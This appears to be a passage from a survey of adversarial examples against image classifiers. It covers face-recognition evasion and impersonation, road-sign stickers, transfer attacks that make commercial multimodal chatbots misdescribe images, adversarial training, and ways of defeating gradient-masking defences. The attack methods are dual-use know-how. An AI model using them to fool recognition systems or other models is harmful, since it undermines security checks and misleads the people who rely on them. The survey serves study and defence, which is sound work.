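Attackers who can't see a network's parameters can compute a change to the image on a surrogate, a network of their own, and hope it also fools the target. These transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. With seven PGD steps, Mądry and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 50.0% by attacking it directly. Its accuracy was 64.2% under changes computed on an independently trained copy and 86.0% under changes computed on an ordinary network of the same design. Carlini and Wagner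 made transfer more likely by continuing the search until the wrong class's score led by a wide margin.

Query-based attacks instead submit altered images to the target and use its answers to guide further changes. An attacker who sees the scores could estimate each slope by nudging one colour value up and then down, but a 224 by 224 colour image would need 301,056 queries for a single step. Practical methods use random sampling to reduce the number of queries. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to an error. Other methods need only the final label but use more queries. The target's operator may notice thousands of nearly identical images, which a transfer attack doesn't need to send.

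### AutoAttack and the fall of standard networks

A defence that stops one attack may not stop another, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack. The first two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size whenever progress stalls. One uses the ordinary training loss and the other uses the rescaled loss. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. The tester doesn't have to tune anything, which removes a common cause of inflated robustness results. Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it lowered the reported robust accuracy of nearly all of the roughly 50 published defences they tried.

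*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, falls from about 76.5% to zero.

No stronger attack could lower these figures, but they depend on a threat model that favors the attacker. The attacker knows every parameter, computes a separate change for each image and feeds exact pixel values to the network without going through a camera.

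### Evading a match and impersonating a person

Attacks on face recognition systems aim at either evasion or impersonation. In evasion, also called dodging, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised, for example by a camera that checks passers-by against a watchlist. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be recognised as a specific other person, for example to unlock that person's phone. Evasion would not unlock the phone, because it already stays locked for strangers.

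A network that classifies faces into a fixed list of people is open to the attacks described above. Evasion lowers the score of the attacker's own class, and impersonation raises that of the target's class. Most current systems compare embeddings instead, so the attack works on the similarity score. Let $e(\cdot)$ be the embedding, $x$ the attacker's new photograph, $a$ an enrolled photograph of the attacker, $b$ one of the target, and $\tau$ the match threshold:

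$$\text{evasion: } \cos\big(e(x+\delta),e(a)\big)<\tau \qquad \text{impersonation: } \cos\big(e(x+\delta),e(b)\big)\ge\tau$$

PGD then follows the gradient of the similarity. The target need not have appeared in the training data, because one photograph is enough to compute $e(b)$. However, an attack that succeeds at a loose threshold may fail at a strict one.

Impersonation is usually harder than evasion. In the invented comparisons used earlier, with a threshold of 0.60, a same-person score of 0.74 has to fall by a little over 0.14 to escape a match, while a different-person score of 0.17 has to rise by 0.43 to produce one. An impersonator also has to reach one small region of the embedding space, while an evader can move in almost any direction. If embeddings of 512 numbers pointed in random directions, only about two in a trillion would reach a similarity of 0.30 with a chosen face, though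 real embeddings are not spread so evenly. Evasion is harder when the gallery holds several photographs of the evader, because the altered face must fall below the threshold for all of them.

### Printed glasses, patches and altered signs

Outside the laboratory, an attacker can usually change only the scene in front of the camera, not the pixels of the image. A printed pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers therefore compute a pattern that succeeds on average over many views, and favour colours that a printer can reproduce. They also replace the usual limit on the size of the pixel changes with a limit on area, so the pattern may be obvious to people as long as it covers only a small area, such as a pair of glasses.

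Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter (2016) tested printed eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime*. Three of the researchers were photographed wearing the frames, and two networks classified the photographs, one choosing from a fixed list of 10 people and the other from a list of 143. For each wearer on each network, evasion succeeded in at least 80% of the photographs, and in four of the six cases it succeeded in all of them. Each wearer also tried to impersonate one person per network. The success rate was above 87% in four of these cases and about 16% in the other two, so it depended heavily on who was imitating whom. The researchers knew the networks' parameters. They took the photographs in a room without outside windows, at a set distance, with a neutral expression and little head movement. The experiment shows that a wearable object can fool a face recognition network, but it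 provides little evidence of how well the attack would work in a street, because it tested only three people in one room.

An adversarial patch is a printed image that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene, without computing a new change for each photograph. In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana, which a network labelled correctly with 97% confidence. When they put a patch designed to suggest a toaster beside the banana, the network labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch is not disguised, and it shifts the classifier's output away from the real object. Part of the effect comes from forcing a single label on a scene with several objects, since a photograph of a banana beside a real toaster would also have two reasonable labels.

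Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a network read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The attack succeeded in all 15 stationary photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. It also succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from video shot in a moving car. The classifier distinguished only 17 kinds of American road sign, and the researchers had access to its parameters. They also cropped the sign out of each picture before classifying it, whereas a car's vision system has to locate the sign first and captures many images of it during one approach.

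### Road signs and cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial sign reader under real driving conditions. The signs came from a black-box method, so an attacker can make a working product fail without access to its network. The experiment covered only one product, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

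A much broader test, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, points to a low success rate. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading US brands. They tried three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including a version of the method by Eykholt and colleagues. Each attack had two variants, computed on different surrogate networks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

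The attack failed in all three runs for 28 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average transfer success rate in the original papers was 51.6%. Both successes involved stop signs on the same car model, which still recognised speed-limit signs under every attack. One of the successful attacks had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper, so neither a high nor a low rate on academic networks reliably predicts the result on a particular car.

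Poor copying seems unlikely to explain why the attacks failed. The three teams hadn't released their code, so the tests used copies, but on the academic networks from the original papers these scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% for the originals. The small number of runs is a more serious limitation. An attack with a true success rate of 60% would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The tests also took place on a sunny rooftop car park at 5 mph, which gave the cars plenty of time to recognize the signs.

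Wang and colleagues suggest that memory protects many of the cars from attacks that hide signs. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it was hidden, even if it had been visible for only a second. A hiding attack must then succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it worked 90% of the time on each of ten independent stretches of road, it would keep the sign hidden throughout only 35% of approaches. Memory helps attacks that make a false sign appear, because one success is enough. At 20% per stretch, such an attack would succeed in 89% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

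Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the car that was fooled had it. Differences between the surrogate networks and the commercial ones probably account for many of the failed attacks, but outsiders can't check this because the manufacturers don't publish their networks.

### Face systems and multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

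Recent physical attacks on face recognition use methods other than glasses. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) uses printed patches to evade recognition without access to the target model's parameters, and tests them on consenting volunteers in a controlled setting. *Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts a nineteenth-century stage illusion to place a reflection between the face and the camera. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source face models. It also got past software designed to detect blended photographs of two people, and software designed to detect masks or pictures held up to the camera.

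In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), researchers tested an electromagnetic interference attack using photographs from an existing collection, which they re-photographed on a laptop screen. This kept expression and pose identical between normal and attacked images and makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it leaves out the movement of a live face.

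Researchers have tested commercial systems less often. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) notes this gap and partly fills it with patterns that a person displays on a smartphone screen to avoid recognition. The researchers computed the patterns on their own face models, then tried them on commercial online services and one real camera. They report better evasion than earlier attacks achieved, but this doesn't show that the attack is reliable, and one camera can't represent the market in the way that Wang and colleagues' four cars begin to. The researchers also aimed for evasion, so their result reveals little about whether a stranger could pass as an enrolled user.

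More evidence exists for commercial multimodal models, which are chatbots that accept images as well as text. The usual test alters a source picture so that the chatbot will describe it as if it were an unrelated target picture. These are transfer attacks, in which researchers compute the change on open models and send the altered picture to the closed ones. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method.

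Newer models are not necessarily harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7.

Success rates in these tests depend partly on the threshold researchers choose for how similar the chatbot's description must be to the target picture. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a strict threshold of 0.9, its attack succeeded on 3.3% of pairs for GPT-5.2 and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged about 7% over six models. The average similarity over those six models was about 0.51, close to the 0.54 that accompanied the 66.7% success rate. The attacks and the models differ, but most of the gap between 7% and 67% probably comes from the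 threshold. The altered pictures often move the description partway towards the target but seldom all the way. That could be enough for an attacker who only needs the chatbot to misreport a picture, but not for one who needs it to read out a particular document.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine learning systems mostly rely on simple tricks, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

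Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained records from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fraudulent web pages. In July 2022, its results were uncertain for some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

Their explanation is largely economic. Attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, including skilled people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner was the last. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Ranking attacks by number of queries, as research usually does, misses that difference in time. Deployed systems also contain more than one model.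 Facebook's spam filter has several layers, the first of which block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and it returns its verdict after a delay. This makes it hard for an attacker to run the query searches that work in a laboratory.

The evidence has gaps, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove their claim. The phishing sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. An incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a successful adversarial image may look like an ordinary mistake by the software. The case studies also concern web pages and spam, whereas someone trying to get past a face scanner has different options and may get only one attempt.

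*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients, but it points out that an attacker could instead test random changes and keep whichever worked best, as query-based attacks on images do. If so, the weakness isn't necessarily safe to ignore just because the record shows no attackers calculating gradients. The argument includes no example of an attacker doing this, though. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, citing Apruzzese and colleagues rather than an independent search.

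Lists of "real-world" attacks need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a number of them, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics were testing real products without malice. In others, fooling the model would not have given a realistic attacker what they wanted.

The catalogue includes crimes against face recognition, and the methods were cruder than those in the laboratory. In China, two people defeated a tax authority's face check by turning purchased photographs into videos and feeding them to the system in place of a live camera image. They then issued fake invoices worth tens of millions of dollars. In the United States, a man passed an identity check for unemployment benefits using forged driving licences with photographs of himself in a wig. The system accepted him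 because his face matched the photograph on the forged licence.

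## Adversarial training: how far it has come and what it costs

The attacks that reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero can also supply training material. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images altered with their one-step method, and Mądry and colleagues developed the idea into the form of adversarial training that most later work builds on. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the training error $J$ small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

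$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack, the outer minimum is training, and the computer alternates between the two. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses settings that are typical for CIFAR-10. The computer takes a batch of 1,024 images and randomly changes each one within the budget of 8/255. With the parameters frozen, it runs ten PGD steps of 2/255 on every image, enough to move any colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It then freezes the attacked images and updates the parameters on them as in ordinary training. The next batch needs new attacks because the old ones targeted a network that has since changed. An update therefore takes about nine times as much computation as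 an ordinary one.

Training with fewer attack steps takes less compute but can fail. A network trained against a one-step attack can suddenly become good at resisting that attack and lose its robustness to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a fast method that avoided this failure in only half its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy with a small network on CIFAR-10. Only a method with several attack steps did better in the comparison, and it used several times as much compute.

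### TRADES and synthetic images

The objective above pays no direct attention to clean images. A popular alternative from 2019, TRADES, splits the training error into two parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[J(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for an image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first part rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the answers under attack, whatever the correct label is.

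Suppose a network gives a cat picture probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% for cat, dog and truck, and an attack changes them to 40%, 55% and 5%. The clean error is 0.17 and the divergence is 0.44. With $\beta=5$, the total loss is $0.17 + 5 \times 0.44 \approx 2.4$, nearly all of it from the divergence. A larger $\beta$ should therefore improve robustness, up to a point, and lower clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with $\beta=3$ and then fell.

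More training images have helped more than changes to the training formula. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers now add synthetic ones from diffusion models, which are networks that make a picture by removing random noise in stages. Researchers request a class for each picture, so every picture comes with a label. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With real images alone, its accuracy was 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, those figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. The gain is probably unusually large because transformers easily overfit small datasets, but it fits the fragile-pattern account, which predicts that robust training needs more data.

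### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The table follows the CIFAR-10 record at a budget of 8/255. All but the last row come from the leaderboard at RobustBench.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Original adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
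| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Networks also grew over these years, but three leaderboard entries use the same large convolutional network, WideResNet-70-16. It scored 57.1% when trained without extra images, 65.9% with extra photographs and 70.7% with 50 million synthetic images. The 70.7% result comes from a different study with its own training settings, so data may not explain the whole difference.

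Some AutoAttack results on the leaderboard were too high, so RobustBench accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence and lists the lowest accuracy found in a "best known" column. These attacks lowered the scores of four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks by more than a percentage point. Two of the four use MeanSparse, an add-on that damps small variations inside a network after training. MeanSparse seemed to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.7% to 75.3%, until a stronger attack lowered the figure to 73.1%. The other MeanSparse network on this leaderboard and one on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, also seemed to improve until stronger attacks put their accuracy slightly below that of the same networks without the add-on.

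For most entries, the two columns agree to within a tenth of a point. This is reassuring only when someone has tried a stronger attack, because the columns also agree when nobody has.

The 75.0% in the last row is the highest figure for CIFAR-10 without such an add-on. The network is an ordinary transformer. RobustBench doesn't list it, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, where the leaderboard's best network reaches 42.7% and Wu and colleagues reach 44.1%.

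### How far scale can go

If more data and larger networks brought the record to 75%, still more of both might finish the job. To estimate how much, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. Their measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and would be zero for a perfect generator. They then fitted a formula for the error $L$ that remains after training:

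$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in TRADES. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects $E$. Better synthetic images lower $E$, though not to zero.

The formula showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. Network size and data should grow at about the same rate, and a larger training run that followed this rule produced the 73.7% result.

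Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$.

The forecast therefore extrapolates the fitted curve across nearly nine orders of magnitude, based on one family of networks, one training method and one dataset of small images. It is good evidence that scaling up the current approach is a poor plan, but weaker evidence for the exact height of the plateau, because a different design could follow a different curve.

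Wu and colleagues' transformers provide a partial test. After the same number of training passes, the smaller one scored 71.3% with 22 billion operations per image, while the previous record holder scored 70.7% with 39 billion. This comparison is too favorable to the transformer because the record holder was badly proportioned, as was already clear from the results of the 79-million-parameter network. The larger transformer needed five times as many passes to improve from 72.2% to 75.0%, so it also had diminishing returns.

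### Attacked images that people also misread

A plateau below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images no longer look like their labelled class. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The three people labelled an average of about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted plateau.

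The attack does not account for all of the missing tenth. The team members' accuracy on attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, so they also misread more than a tenth of the originals. Those errors alone would lower accuracy by about three points. Under a stricter count, an image is valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By that count, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fit their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, such as choosing another animal for an image labelled "horse". Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

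The human score comes from only three colleagues who knew what the experiment was about, and its close match with the plateau may be partly luck. The invalid images are harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues had acknowledged that images outside the dataset might lie closer to another class than the dataset's photographs do, and an attack can create such images. When that happens, a network that kept its original answer would be marked correct even though people would disagree with it.

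### ImageNet

Scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 aren't comparable, because the usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is half as large. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with a previous best of 59.6% robust accuracy. The test used 5,000 images, so the margin of error is a little over one point. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.1% as the top ImageNet result on RobustBench, so the leaderboard is about nine points behind the best result reported here. The 62.1% result also comes from a MeanSparse network and was tested only with AutoAttack.

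Wang and colleagues' transformer has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Most of the training used images shrunk to 84 pixels wide and weak, two-step attacks. A short final stage used full-size images and three-step attacks. Because the images had captions instead of class labels, the network learned to match the embedding of each attacked image to that of its caption. Training took about 12 times the computation of the previous record holder. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken another 20 times as much.

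Larger networks helped much only when the training set grew too. Moving from a large to a huge transformer added 0.2 points of robustness with the standard ImageNet training set, but 2.2 points with a version ten times the size. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau at the largest scale they tried. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 forecast, because their results stop at 71% and nobody has fitted a comparable curve to them.

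### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks normally report clean accuracy without the figure for an ordinary network of the same design, so it is hard to see how much accuracy the network lost by being made robust. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. The fairest comparison uses only networks whose exact design also has a published accuracy under ordinary training.

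| Test set and budget | Networks with an exact match | Average loss against the same design | Average loss of all networks against the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 of 98 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 9 of 20 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 of 38 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 of 30 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

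These averages include networks from 2018 to 2024 and overstate how much accuracy on unaltered images is lost to adversarial training today on CIFAR-10. One common design, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 96.0% with ordinary training and 92.4% after adversarial training with 20 million synthetic images, a loss of 3.6 points. The ordinary version had no synthetic images to learn from, so this difference does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. On ImageNet, the average may understate the loss, because Bunzel took the ordinary scores from an older training recipe when better ones existed.

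The right-hand column needs more caution. Bunzel also gives a "best" ordinary network trained without extra data, but its score matches the best overall score on every leaderboard. For ImageNet, that score is the 91.0% of CoCa, which was trained on billions of outside images, so the filter for extra data evidently failed. Several figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. For example, one caption lists every CIFAR-10 network as having clean accuracy below 64%, but the average is 87.5%.

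The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) found that training at 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of three ImageNet networks by 20 to 25 points. Giving each training image its own budget recovered more than ten of those points but reduced robustness against attacks at the full 16/255 by 13 points.

Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to run two networks and combine their answers. The best such pair on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. The top single network has similar robust accuracy, 42.7%, but only 75.2% clean accuracy. Part of the usual loss is therefore avoidable, as Yang and colleagues expected, but no network on the four leaderboards matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network.

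### Changes the network did not train for

Adversarial training doesn't penalise errors outside its budget. A network trained at 4/255 may resist a change of 5/255, but the training objective doesn't require it to. The same is true of attacks whose size is measured with a different norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. An ℓ1 budget of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black pixels of an ImageNet picture completely white, which an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 does not allow.

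Wang and colleagues tested networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Their largest network kept 71.0% accuracy against those attacks, 70.4% against Euclidean changes of length 2, and 46.7% against ℓ1 changes of 75. An earlier network, Swin-B, kept 56.2%, 47.9% and 23.9% on the same tests. Robustness therefore carries over to other norms, but unevenly, and an attacker who can choose the norm will choose the one the network resists least. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to a network's first layers and its training improved robustness to the attack used in training, and improved robustness to other attacks even more, so testing only the trained norm would have missed most of the benefit.

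Worst-case accuracy may also be the wrong measure when nobody is attacking. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a network still gives the right answer after a random change:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta)=y\right]$$

If one in a million permitted changes to an image fools a classifier, its probabilistic robustness for that image is 99.9999%, yet the image counts as a failure in robust accuracy. Probabilistic robustness is the more sensible measure for sensor noise. It gives little assurance against an attacker who can search for the one change that works, and it depends on which random changes the tester samples.

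*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks and seven image collections. Adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, while requiring little or nothing extra. The specialised methods kept more accuracy on clean images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but left networks more exposed to computed attacks. They may be the better choice for a system that faces only random disturbance.

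All these results are for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. They don't translate directly into robustness for face recognition, which depends on embeddings of people who weren't in the training data. The inner attack would have to aim at evasion or impersonation instead of a wrong class, and a useful test would report both false matches and false non-matches under attack, at a threshold set on clean images. At a strict threshold, even a small rise in the scores of different-person pairs could matter, and the size of that rise can't be inferred from a robust accuracy of 70% on animals and vehicles.

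### Do robust networks see as people do?

Some evidence suggests that a network that ignores changes people can't see also classifies images more as people do in general. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work finding that changes computed to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too, and their own deceptive images are further examples. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment using pictures that an ordinary and a robust network labeled differently, in which people tended to agree with the robust network's labels.

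Across a wide range of networks, similarity to human behaviour or primate brain recordings is only weakly linked to adversarial robustness. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 networks on 105 benchmarks, many of which measure such similarity. Average similarity to brain recordings explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy at a tiny perturbation budget of 0.25/255 and 3% at 1/255, while similarity to human behaviour explained 6% and zero. Some individual benchmarks explained more, especially those measuring how a network responds to texture. Even the largest budget was only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, so the study mostly separates fragile networks from slightly less fragile ones. Hoak and colleagues also left out seven networks with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not work properly on them. They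 suspect that earlier reports overstated those networks' robustness.

Reznik and colleagues set a harder test for networks that are already robust. They took four leading ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and used an image generator to search for pictures that one would confidently classify as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. The generator kept the pictures looking like objects of some kind. Ten of the 60 participants judged each of the resulting 1,008 pictures by choosing between the two labels.

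Each of the four networks agreed with participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures built around its disagreements with the other networks. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' scores are less bad than they sound, because when two networks give opposite answers and a person must pick one, the average for the four can only be 50%. The scores do show that no network matched people much better than the others. If one had drawn the line between categories where people do, it would have scored about 86% and the others correspondingly less.

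Seventeen other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures give the better measure of the general gap between networks and people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed among themselves only 67.2% of the time, so they don't all differ from people in the same way. The more robust networks among the 17 agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

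The experiment included no networks trained without adversarial examples, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to human judgement. The pictures were also unusual by design, and people may agree with the same networks far more often about everyday photographs. The mismatch doesn't mean the training failed, because adversarial training at 4/255 controls a network's answers only for images very close to real photographs. The network can still classify other images in ways that people would not.

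## Other defences, and the attempts to break them

Because adversarial training is slow and usually lowers clean accuracy, researchers have proposed hundreds of defences that need less computation. Most leave the network largely unchanged and clean the image first, reject images that look attacked, or add something random or irregular to the computation. Nearly all did well in their inventors' own tests, but most failed when other researchers designed attacks against them. Adversarial training held up under such attacks.

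### Cleaning, detecting and randomising

The simplest cleaning methods are meant to erase a small adversarial change by blurring the image, compressing it as a JPEG or reducing its number of colour levels. Purification, a more elaborate method, uses a generative model trained on ordinary pictures to replace the image with a similar one that looks more like those pictures.

A detector rejects suspicious images without changing how the classifier labels the rest. It may be a second network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, or a statistical test on the values inside the classifier. Every detector also rejects some clean images, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

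Other defences are designed to make the attacker's calculation fail. Some resize the image by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network, so the attacker can't predict exactly how the network will process the image. Others add a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient for the attacker to follow. Many defences combine several of these methods.

### Hiding the slope without removing the error

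If a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32, 108 and 109 both become 96, so the calculated slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But adding 8 to 108 gives 116, which rounds to 128, so the network receives a change of 32 instead of 8. For this value, the rounding makes errors easier to cause, even though it also makes them harder to find.

In gradient masking, the slope of the model's loss no longer points towards nearby errors, though the errors are still there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this, and an attack that gets round each. The attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

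If a cleaning step $g$ has no usable slope, the attacker runs the image through $g$ and the network $f$ as normal, but calculates the slope as if $g$ had returned the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works when $g(x)$ is close to $x$, which it must be for the network to still recognise the picture. In the rounding example, the attacker now gets a direction and can keep taking small steps until the value crosses 112 and rounds up.

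For a random defence, the slope from one draw may be useless for the next. The attacker averages over many draws $t_1,\dots,t_n$ of the random step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The third cause is a long loop of computation, in which slopes shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. An attacker can replace the loop with a simpler function when calculating the slope, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

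Some test results reveal gradient masking. An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, and many small steps should work better than one large step. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the attack is probably faulty, and the reported robust accuracy is too high.

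### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

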